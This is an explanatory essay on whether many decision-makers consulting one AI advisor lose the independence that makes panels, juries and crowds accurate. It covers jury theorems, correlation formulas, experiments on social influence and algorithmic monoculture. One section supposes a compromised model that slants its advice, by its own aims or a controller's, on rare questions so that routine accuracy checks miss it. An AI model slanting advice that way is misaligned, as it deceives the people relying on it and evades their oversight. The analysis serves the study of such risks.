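# Shared AI Advisors and the Diversity of Human Judgment

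## Why several independent checkers catch more errors than one

Institutions often ask several people to approve an irreversible decision, although one person could do it faster. Suppose eleven reviewers decide by majority vote whether a city may demolish an old bridge. Each reviewer reads the engineers' file and judges whether the bridge is beyond repair, as the engineers claim, before voting. These reviewers are checkers, people whose task is to approve, reject or correct a decision. Jurors, appeal judges, intelligence analysts, journal referees and the second radiologist to read a scan are also checkers.

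Groups of checkers catch errors partly because their members make different mistakes. Checkers can now consult an AI model before they decide, and several of them may well use the same one. A shared advisor is one AI model, or a few similar ones, that many checkers consult on the same kind of question. It could leave each checker better informed but also give all of them the same blind spots. Which effect is larger depends on facts about people and models, and on some fairly simple mathematics of groups, most of it much older than AI.

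### Votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems*, state it for a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is greater than one half, and that members err independently, so learning that one of them erred gives no information about whether another did. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, which avoid ties) and approaches certainty as the group grows.

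Suppose eleven bridge reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least six of them err on the same case, so it is right about 92% of the time. A majority of three such reviewers would be right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. Adding reviewers lowers the majority's accuracy if each reviewer is right less than half the time. With eleven reviewers who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right in only about a quarter of cases.

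Independence is the harder premise to satisfy, and a secret ballot is not enough to ensure it. Reviewers who never meet have still read the same witness statements and learned the same methods, and they may have sat in the same overheated room. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and Spiekermann call these common causes and note that they usually push people's errors in the same direction.

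Suppose that in the bridge case the file is sound five times out of six, and each reviewer is then right 80% of the time. In the sixth case the file is misleading, perhaps because the inspector measured the wrong pier, and each reviewer is right only 20% of the time. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of eleven is now right in only about 83% of cases, so the panel's error rate has roughly doubled, from 8% to 17%. Adding reviewers barely helps. A panel of 1,001 would also be right about 83% of the time, because it would get almost every sound file right and almost every misleading file wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann have a theorem showing that larger groups in this situation still do somewhat better but never approach certainty. Apart from cases where the evidence is neutral, the ceiling on their accuracy is the probability that the shared evidence points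 the right way.

Copying is a more direct way to lose independence. In one classical model, each member of a panel copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. If all ten colleagues copy the leader, the eleven votes carry only as much information as one, and the panel's accuracy falls back to 70%. A shared AI advisor could take the leader's place.

### Estimates

Checkers often have to supply a number instead of a vote: what a repair would cost, or how likely a bridge is to fail. The usual way to combine numbers is to average them, and an exact identity governs how well that works:

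group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from the group's own average. If two reviewers guess 90 and 120 when the true cost is 100, their average is 105, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual guesses are off by 10 and 20, so their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Each guess is 15 from the group's average, so the spread is 225. The group's squared error (25) equals the average individual squared error (250) minus the spread (225).

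If the first guess were 110 instead of 90, that reviewer would still be off by 10, and the average individual squared error would still be 250. But the spread would fall to 25, and the group's squared error would rise to 225. Neither reviewer is less accurate, but their average now misses by 15 instead of 5 because both guesses are above the truth and their errors no longer partly cancel.

The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any set of estimates, whether or not people made them independently. At a given level of individual accuracy, more spread means a smaller group error. But if the spread grows because people guess more wildly, their individual errors grow too, and the group may gain nothing. The identity is therefore not a reason to encourage disagreement for its own sake. An advisor who makes everyone more accurate will usually reduce both the individual errors and the spread,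 and the identity does not determine which falls more.

*Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes an exercise in which Jack Soll, a professor there, asks students how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. The answers range from $20 to $2,000, but the class average is $70, and the true figure is $69. Soll puts the average error of a randomly chosen student at $45. Averaging two students' answers reduces it to $35, and averaging three reduces it to $30. The gains keep shrinking after that, so going from one person to two helps as much as going from ten to fifty.

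### What dependence costs

The shrinking gains have a formula. Suppose n people make estimates that are right on average, and that each person's error has variance s² (the typical squared size of the error). Let r be the error correlation, a measure from −1 to 1 of how far two people err on the same questions in the same direction. The variance of the group's average is then

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

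The formula comes from squaring the sum of the n errors and dividing by n². The square has n terms of size s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) cross terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair. As the group grows, the part divided by n shrinks toward zero, but the part with r alone stays the same.

Fully independent people would have r = 0 and a variance of s²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judgments, which is how many fully independent judgments a partly dependent group is worth:

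n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty-five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 25/5.8, or about 4.3, independent people. A correlation that small might not be noticeable in a plot of two reviewers' errors against each other.

| People in the group | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
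| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| no limit | no limit | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The bottom row is 1/r, the upper limit on how many independent people a group can be worth when its members' errors have correlation r. At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is five, however large the group is. As the group grows, lowering the correlation soon helps more than adding members.

The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to votes, though a reasonable one. In the bridge case with the occasional misleading file, the error correlation is about 0.24, which makes eleven reviewers worth about 3.3 independent ones. Their 83% does fall between the scores of three and five independent reviewers. The formula also leaves out any bias that everyone shares on every question. If all twenty-five people habitually guess 10 too low, their average will be 10 too low, whatever r is.

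Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, work out the general case, in which people may differ in accuracy and each pair may have its own correlation. They find that the average of a crowd usually beats an individual from it, even when the members are biased and dependent, so dependence reduces a group's advantage but usually doesn't reverse it. They also find that the best person to add is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's, just as an investor buys an asset that does well when the others do badly.

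Independent errors can make a less accurate judge a better addition than a more accurate one. Suppose an unbiased reviewer has a typical error of 10 and one of two candidates will join her. The first is as accurate as she is, but his errors correlate with hers at 0.8. Averaging their judgments gives a typical error of about 9.5. The second has a typical error of 14, but his errors are uncorrelated with hers. Averaging his judgments with hers gives a typical error of about 8.6.

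### When people see one another's answers

So far r has been fixed, but in practice people find out what others think, and their estimates move closer together. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how this affects a group in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They seated 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, twelve to a session, and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Every student answered each question five times in a row. Between rounds, the students saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual estimates, depending on the question. The experimenters paid them only for accuracy, not for agreeing with others.

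When students could see the others' estimates, the spread of estimates fell sharply and the students grew more confident, but the group's error hardly changed. The estimates also shifted so that the true value lay nearer the edge of their range. In a group of twelve, at best six estimates lie on each side of the true value, and seeing the others' estimates cut the number on the side with fewer by about one.

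The group's error did fall slightly, mostly when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to a quirk of their questions. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far too high (838 murders, when the true figure was 198), so seeing the average happened to move students closer to the truth. Because of these enormous guesses, the team scored each group by its geometric mean, which is less affected by them and was 174 on the murder question.

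Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, answered that the individual students had become more accurate. This follows from the identity, since if the group's error stays the same while the spread falls, the average individual error has to fall by the same amount. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted the point but warned that an outsider who consults a team of confident experts will tend to assume that the truth lies within their range of answers, and after social influence it often lies near the edge. They called this "collective tunnel vision".

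Both sides seem to be right, and which result matters depends on whether people act on their own answers or on a joint one. If twelve doctors each treat their own patients, those patients benefit when each doctor becomes more accurate. If the twelve sit on a panel and decide jointly, the individual gains help only if the joint verdict improves too.

Later, much larger experiments found that social influence sometimes hurts and sometimes helps. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas to nearly 2,000 people. As a crowd, participants who saw the running consensus before answering did worse than those who saw nothing. Those who saw only the three latest answers, or three of the most confident ones, did about as well as people answering alone. A plausible reason, which the experiment did not isolate, is that everyone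 sees nearly the same running consensus, while the three latest answers change from one person to the next.

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, first reanalysed older data, in which exchanging numerical estimates had improved the group's average in 61% of trials. They then ran a new experiment with 4,000 people in groups of twenty. Exchanging numbers improved the average in 45% of trials and open discussion in 54%, neither distinguishable from chance. People's starting estimates predicted whether discussion helped. It improved the average in 69% of trials when most members began on the same side of the group's average as the truth, but in only 40% when most began on the wrong side. Becker and colleagues suggest that discussion gives extra influence to whoever talks most. Talkative people were barely more accurate than quiet ones, so the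 group in effect moves towards a randomly chosen member.

Concentrated influence can sometimes improve a group's estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Where the first estimates had a long tail of wild guesses, groups did better when a few members carried more weight. A few wild guesses can distort a plain average, and an influential member picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them. Where the first estimates followed a bell curve, equal influence worked better.

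In these experiments, the influence came mostly from other members of the crowd, who on average knew no more than the people they influenced. The results may not apply to an advisor that is right more often than the people consulting it. Influence should still help when it moves the group towards the truth, but if a single source has a strong influence, the group's accuracy should depend largely on which direction that source moves it.

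### Errors, questions and values

The mathematics so far covers only the benefit of making different errors. The bridge reviewers all answer the same fixed question, and the group is more accurate than its individual members because their wrong answers partly cancel. People in a varied group also ask different questions and hold different values, which voting theorems don't cover.

Independent reviewers may ask different questions. One might ask whether traffic could use another route during repairs, and another might ask whether the firm that wrote the report would also get the demolition contract. One person who asks the decisive question can be enough, even without a majority. If each of eleven reviewers independently has a 10% chance of thinking of it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. If all eleven take their questions from the same checklist, the chance stays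 at 10%. Condorcet's theorem doesn't account for this, because it assumes the question and the options are already set.

The benefit comes during deliberation, before anyone votes, though deliberation also makes members somewhat less independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that when members share their sources they become more alike, but each also reasons from a wider range of sources. That wider range may be worth more than the lost independence, but a group whose members already think alike has little to share.

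Reviewers can also differ in their values. Suppose all eleven agree that the repair would cost 40 million and leave a very small risk of collapse. They may still disagree about whether an old bridge is worth 40 million, or about how small a risk is acceptable. Neither side has necessarily made a mistake, so there may be no errors to cancel. Jury theorems require one option to be correct by a standard that exists before the vote, and philosophers dispute whether moral and political choices meet that requirement. Some may, since a society that has already agreed on a standard could judge a panel against it. Where no such standard exists, a variety of values makes it more likely that someone on the panel weighs things as the people affected by the decision do, and a panel could lose that benefit without making any more factual errors.

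Homogenization means that people's outputs or judgments become more alike. It can affect their errors, their questions or their values, and evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

One view is that shared AI advice weakens a group of checkers, because they can catch one another's errors when those errors differ, but not when the advice leads them all to make the same one. The opposing view is that shared advice improves the group by helping more checkers reach the right answer, so that the only disagreements lost are those caused by mistakes. A third view is that the result depends on how checkers use the advice, such as whether they commit to their own judgment before seeing it.

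## The case that a shared advisor weakens a group of checkers

People who worry that shared AI advice weakens groups usually concede that it helps the individuals who take it. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) grant that language models can be powerful assistants for individuals. But these AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn to produce text from the regularities in huge amounts of existing text, so common phrasings, opinions and ways of reasoning dominate their output and rare ones fade. Hundreds of millions of people then consult the same few models.

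Sourati and colleagues discuss language, perspective and reasoning, and reasoning probably matters most for checkers. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had to learn to classify vehicles, most of which followed a simple rule while a few broke it. Prompting the model to reason step by step made it four times slower to learn the right labels, because it overgeneralised from the regular cases. If every member of a panel picked up that habit, the panel would be bad at catching exceptions, which are often the reason for having a second checker. People who never use AI may also be affected. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an article from the University of Southern California, Sourati says he would feel pressure to express himself as the people around him do, because their way would seem more credible.

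A team of 28 scientists led by Jason Burton of Copenhagen Business School raised a related worry in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. Models learn from what is online and may leave out minority views. According to the Max Planck Society's summary of the article, *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, the result can be a false sense of agreement. A reviewer with an unusual doubt might consult a model, not find the doubt in its answer, and keep quiet, so the panel would lose an objection the reviewer still believed. Burton's team also list benefits, including translation and writing help that let more people take part in a discussion.

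Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 of "monocultures of knowing" in science, in which researchers all study the world in the same way. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) summarises their argument that AI tools contain hidden choices, such as which sources to consult and how to rank the results. Researchers who adopt a tool also adopt its choices, and may believe they are exploring every possibility while they converge on a few. This matches the case in the bridge example where eleven reviewers take all their questions from one checklist.

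### Eleven reviewers and one advisor

These arguments show the direction of the harm but not its size, which a small extension of the jury theorem can roughly estimate. The eleven bridge reviewers are again each right with probability p = 0.7 when judging alone, but all of them can now consult the same AI advisor, which is right with probability a = 0.85. On each case, each reviewer adopts the advisor's answer with probability f = 0.6, called the reliance rate, and otherwise judges alone. All three values are illustrative.

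Each reviewer is now right with probability

fa + (1 − f)p = 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.79

so the advisor raises individual accuracy from 70% to 79%.

For the panel, it helps to separate the cases where the advice is right from those where it is wrong. When the advice is right, a reviewer who adopts it is right, and so is a reviewer who judges alone and judges well. The probability of one or the other is f + (1 − f)p = 0.88, and a majority of eleven such reviewers is right 99.9% of the time. When the advice is wrong, only a reviewer who judges alone and judges well is right, which has probability (1 − f)p = 0.28. A majority of eleven is then right only about 6% of the time. Weighting the two by how often each happens gives

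0.85 × 0.999 + 0.15 × 0.058 ≈ 0.86

With the advisor, each reviewer is more accurate, but the majority is wrong 14% of the time, up from about 8% without it. The error correlation between any two reviewers is now about 0.28, so the panel of eleven is equivalent to about three independent reviewers.

Enlarging the panel wouldn't help. In a very large group, the majority almost always lands on whichever answer each member is more likely to give. When the advice is wrong, the group therefore gets the right answer only if (1 − f)p is above one half, which means

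f < 1 − 1/(2p)

With p = 0.7 the limit is about 0.29. If reliance is below the limit, a large group outvotes bad advice and is almost certain to be right. Above the limit, the group is right exactly when its advisor is, so its accuracy is a. The limit is higher for better reviewers, but not by much. It is 0.44 for people who are right 90% of the time on their own, and 0.5 for people who never err on their own.

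| Reliance rate f | One reviewer | Majority of 11 | Majority of 11 when the advice is wrong | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 93% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 92% | 66% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 89% | 29% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 86% | 6% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 85% | 0.2% | 85% |
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 0% | 85% |

A little reliance on the advisor helps the panel of eleven, but once f is slightly above 0.2, the panel is less accurate than it was without the advisor. The effect also depends on the advisor's accuracy. At f = 0.6, the advisor would have to be right about 92% of the time for the panel to match its accuracy without the advisor, which was also about 92%.

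The most doubtful assumption here is that people adopt bad advice as readily as good advice. Suppose they adopt correct advice 60% of the time but wrong advice only 30% of the time. Individual accuracy then rises to 82%, and the panel is right 92% of the time, almost the same as before. The panel's loss of accuracy therefore depends entirely on reviewers being unable to tell when the advisor is wrong.

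The calculation also assumes that people are just as accurate on the questions the advisor gets wrong as on the others, although some questions are probably hard for everyone. If reviewers alone were right only half the time on the questions the advisor gets wrong, and a bit more than 70% of the time on the rest, the advisor would lower the panel's accuracy from 89% to 85%. The loss is smaller in this case because the panel was less accurate to begin with. The calculation further assumes that reviewers who reject the advice are unaffected by having read it, and that nobody talks before the vote. These two assumptions probably make the loss look too small or too large, depending on the panel.

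### When someone has slanted the advice

An honest advisor's mistakes are scattered over many questions. A compromised model's advice is slanted, either by its own aims or by someone who controls it, and its errors fall where they serve a purpose. For a panel that relies on such a model at f = 0.6, the relevant figure is therefore the majority's accuracy on questions where the advice is wrong. The majority is right about 6% of the time on those questions, whereas the same eleven people judging alone would have been right 92% of the time.

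Adding reviewers makes this worse. With 101 reviewers at the same reliance rate, the majority would be right on such a question less than once in 50,000 times. Checking the advisor's average accuracy may not reveal the slant. If it affects one question in a thousand, the average falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no ordinary test would detect. A shared advisor also makes the panel easier to manipulate, because someone who wanted to swing an independent panel would have to win over several members, but now needs to control only one model.

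The 6% figure again depends on reviewers adopting slanted advice as often as other advice. If the slant were obvious enough to cut reliance to 10% on the questions it affects, the majority would be right 82% of the time. Experiments are needed to find out whether a slant can influence people while staying subtle.

An outsider who sees only the votes will have trouble noticing any of this. Eleven independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time agree unanimously in about 2% of cases, and only about one in 11,000 of their unanimous verdicts is wrong. With the shared advisor (the honest one, right 85% of the time), they are unanimous in 21% of cases, and about one in 50 of those verdicts is wrong. An outsider who knew that each reviewer was now right 79% of the time, but assumed they were independent, would expect only about one in two million unanimous verdicts to be wrong.

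Dissent can also mislead, because when the advice is wrong, the most likely vote is eight to three for the wrong answer, which looks like the result of a thorough debate. An eight-to-three majority is wrong about 31% of the time when reviewers share the advisor, compared with about 1.4% when they are independent.

### Separate work, shared mistakes

The 92% starting figure depends on the assumption that people who work separately make errors independently. Software engineers tested that assumption in the 1980s. They had hoped to make critical programs safer through "N-version programming", in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority output. Engineers had already used a two-version form in the flap controls of the Airbus A310.

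Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with one another. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases.

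Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. These programmers had no advisor in common, only a difficult problem and the ordinary ways of getting it wrong. Programs from different universities shared failures, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

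Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small program. They concluded only that voting among versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and the two later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) formally modeled failures shared between versions and concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce them.

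In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Voting still helped a good deal. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. About two-thirds of all possible trios never failed.

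These experiments both support and weaken the case against shared advice. They show that keeping people in separate rooms doesn't make their errors independent, so a shared advisor adds another common cause of error to the several a group already has. But they also suggest that real panels never reached the full 92%, so such panels have less to lose from a shared advisor.

Organisations may be even less independent than they look. Standards for checking software define an independent checker as one with separate technical staff, management and money. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and license the same AI model. He writes the problem as a formula. Let b be the chance that an author makes a certain error on a given task, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the share of errors that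 get through is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

where the covariance is positive if the tasks on which the author tends to err are also the ones on which the checker tends to miss the error.

Suppose half of the bridge files are easy and half are hard. The engineers make a serious error in 2% of the easy files and 18% of the hard ones, or 10% on average. A reviewer misses 10% of the errors in easy files and 50% of those in hard ones, or 30% on average. Multiplying the averages suggests that 3% of files pass review with a serious error. The true figure is 4.6%, because the reviewer misses the most errors in the files where the engineers make the most. If the engineers drafted the file with the same AI model that the reviewer consults, the reviewer could well miss even more of their errors. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view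 also loses some independence from it.

Ghanem's formula suggests a way to test whether a checker is independent of an author. An institution could plant errors from another source in some files and compare how often the checker misses those with how often it misses the author's own. If it misses the author's errors more often, the two are not independent. The idea that AI systems that write, defend and attack software will all fail together is still a hypothesis, as Ghanem says.

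### A better algorithm and worse hires

In the voting calculation, the harm comes from the cases where the advisor is wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that a shared algorithm can also do harm without a vote or any unusual failure. They imagine two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter, or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

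If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own recruiter instead, it would often get the recruiter's first choice, because the two rankings would often have different people at the top. Under many assumptions about ranking errors, an independent first choice is better on average than a shared second choice. The second firm also benefits when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a strong candidate is more likely to remain.

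A small example shows how the two effects add up. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The averages below use the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which an ordering is less likely the more pairs it gets wrong. When each firm uses its own recruiter, the first hire is worth 1.43 on average and the second 1.05, totaling 2.48. When both use the algorithm, the first hire's average rises to 1.47 but the second's falls to 1.00, totaling 2.47. Yet neither firm gains by switching back to its recruiter while the other keeps the algorithm, because it would sometimes hire first and would then be using the less accurate ranking.

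Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, when their two conditions hold, this can happen at any level of human accuracy. There is always a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither had it. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey. But the conditions do not always hold. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard description of noisy rankings, sharing an algorithm does no harm. In one of their simulations with fifteen candidates, a firm did better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

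The known losses are also small. With three candidates and bell-shaped errors, Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case where sharing the algorithm reduced the total value by about 4%. In a case with three firms, sharing lowered the average value of a hire from 0.552 to 0.551. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since shown that when each firm chooses its own advisor selfishly, the total value is at least half of what the best possible choice of advisors would give. They assume that no hire has negative value and, roughly, that any ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. They call the result reassuring, though losing half would still be a large loss for the firms. This is a worst case, and nothing in either paper suggests that losses near it are common.

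The harm in this result comes from two parties competing for the same few things, so the result doesn't apply directly to a panel that votes on one case. It fits checkers better when they divide up a search. If several analysts each pick the most promising lead from the same AI-made ranking, the leads that the ranking undervalues may get no attention.

### Whether convergence compounds

Sourati and colleagues argue that the advisor will change over time, rather than staying fixed as this section has assumed so far. In their account, people pick up ways of writing and thinking from models, their new writing becomes training data for the next models, and each round narrows the range of both a little further.

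A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of people hold a minority view, and it appears in models' answers at four-fifths of its share among people. In each round, people take their view from a model 60% of the time and otherwise keep their own, and developers then train new models on the resulting views. Each round multiplies the minority's share by 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, a loss of only 12%, but after ten rounds the share has fallen from 10% to 2.8%.

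The natural reply to the argument that convergence compounds is that cultures recover variety. People get bored with what everyone else thinks, young people disagree with old ones, and a firm or a scholar can gain by noticing what others have missed. If 0.6% of the population newly arrives at the minority view in each round, that view's share falls only to 5% and stays there. If 1.2% does, it never falls at all. Convergence therefore compounds only if new dissent arrives slowly compared with the narrowing, and nobody seems to have measured either rate. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks long-term studies of how people's reasoning changes with heavy use of models, and of whether the changes are reversible. They also accept that people who think very differently find it harder to coordinate.

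Fazelpour and colleagues explored part of this in a simulation of science. Each of 100 research teams has a strategy of 20 choices between two options, such as which method to use or which animals to test. In the main setting, the value of each choice depends on nine of the others, so a change that helps one team may hurt another. In each round, a team may copy a more successful neighbour. Otherwise it tries a change, either to one choice within its own expertise or on the advice of an AI system, and keeps the change only if its results improve. The AI system covers half of the choices and always recommends the settings of the currently most successful team.

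This uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies during the search by 25% on average, compared with the same communities without AI. When teams could make the choices the AI advised on largely independently of their other choices, moderate use improved the final results. When the choices depended more on each other, the advice helped little and heavy use left the community worse off, because methods that suited the leading team's circumstances often didn't suit other teams.

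The effect of uniform advice also depended on expertise. Communities whose teams each understood only 5 of the 20 choices kept a small benefit to the end. Where each team understood 15, the advice sped up early progress but often left communities with worse strategies than they would have found without it. This is a concern for panels of experts, which presumably resemble the second group more than the first.

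Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two remedies. Picking at random among the top tenth of teams, instead of always copying the best, helped only when the choices were separable. Advice fitted to each team's own strategy worked much better. It helped on both kinds of problem and, at low rates of use, kept as much variety as without AI, or slightly more. But this personalised system had perfect information about each team's situation and the effect of every change, which no real system has.

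Other assumptions probably make the uniform advice look better than it would be in practice. The simulated teams see at once whether a recommendation helps, so bad advice wastes only one round. Real researchers may follow bad advice for years, and a panel that approves a demolition may never find out that it was wrong. The simulation is less informative about whether variety can recover. Nearly every community settled on a single strategy by the end, with or without AI, and the teams only accept improvements, so lost variety cannot return. In real science, new problems and newcomers with different training keep restarting the search.

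## The case that convergence on good advice is an improvement

If two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, and the patient's treatment depends on who happened to be on duty. Olivier Sibony, a professor of strategy, gives this example in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. In their book *Noise* (2021), Sibony, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the law professor Cass Sunstein call such disagreement noise, which they define as unwanted variability in professional judgments. If a good AI model leads both doctors to the right diagnosis, their judgments converge only by correcting a mistake.

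### One judge per case

Noise can be very large. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. The cases went to judges at random, so differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain much of that gap.

*Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021) describes an experiment in which 48 underwriters at an insurance company priced the same risks. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. If one underwriter charges too much and another too little, the average price may be right, but the company has still made two mistakes.

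Their best-known example comes from a survey of American federal judges. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the sentences that 208 judges chose for the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average prison term was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than three and a half years on average. The facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variation in prison time, and differences in judges' overall severity for 21%. Much of the rest arose because judges weighed the same facts differently, for instance by disagreeing about how serious fraud is compared with bank robbery. Each case had only seven facts, so Clancy and colleagues treat the figures as indicators rather than measures of disparity in real courts.

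Not all of this scatter is error. The judges also named the main purpose of some of their sentences, such as deterring others or rehabilitating the offender, and a majority named the same purpose in only three of the sixteen cases. An advisor that persuaded them all to aim at deterrence would make the sentences more alike without making any of them more correct. It might still make them fairer, because a defendant's prison term would depend less on which judge heard the case.

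Whether scatter averages out depends on how many people judge each case. Kahneman gives the basic equation in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

This is the earlier identity for estimates rearranged, with bias² as the group's squared error and noise² as the spread. Suppose underwriters price a risk 3% too low on average, with a noise of 10%. One underwriter's typical error is about 10.4%. If the company averages independent prices from twelve underwriters, the noise falls to 2.9% and the typical error to 4.2%, most of it bias. Kahneman says in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) that twelve underwriters would eliminate the noise and leave the bias, which is roughly right if their errors are independent.

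Asylum judges and underwriters usually decide alone, so nobody averages their errors, and a shared advisor can't take away the benefits of averaging. Accuracy and consistent treatment of like cases matter most in these decisions, and a good advisor improves both. Sunstein (2022) makes this case for public agencies in *Governing by Algorithm?*, with the caveat that an algorithm can also learn discrimination from its data and apply it consistently.

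The same writers recommend something different for panels. In McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony advises having people judge independently before averaging their judgments, because a group that talks first tends to converge on the boss's answer. *Noise* therefore supports shared advice much more for officials who decide alone than for checkers who vote.

### Whether one algorithm shuts people out

The most detailed defence of sharing algorithms is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by the philosopher Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan. Raghavan knows the opposing case, having co-written the 2021 hiring model in which a more accurate shared algorithm led to worse hires. The paper compares monoculture, in which every firm uses the same algorithm, with "polyculture", in which firms use different ones.

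The most prominent objection to monoculture, from Kathleen Creel and several co-authors, is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it rates badly may find no job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. A candidate the first firm passes over may well be the next firm's top choice, because the first firm's hire has left the pool.

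Whether sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that all ten candidates left without jobs come from the same ethnic group depends on the algorithms available. If each of them ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group gets no jobs, but if none of them does, sharing one guarantees that every group gets some. Under monoculture, one biased algorithm is enough to exclude a group. Hedden and Raghavan show that a group can also be excluded under polyculture without all ninety firms having the same bias, because even a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when all the decisions come from one ranking.

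They also reject the argument that polyculture is fairer because it gives more people a chance. Candidates differ in merit, so fairness may not call for a lottery among them. Even if it does, choosing one candidate outright can be closer to the ideal odds than choosing at random. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the first is closer to that than tossing a coin.

Other worries are that a single algorithm might leave rejected applicants no way to improve, or give everyone one target to game. Hedden and Raghavan think these considerations count both for and against a single algorithm. A decent algorithm responds to things people can change, such as their qualifications. Under polyculture, sending more applications helps, which favours applicants with time and money. Applicants may also still benefit from gaming one firm's algorithm.

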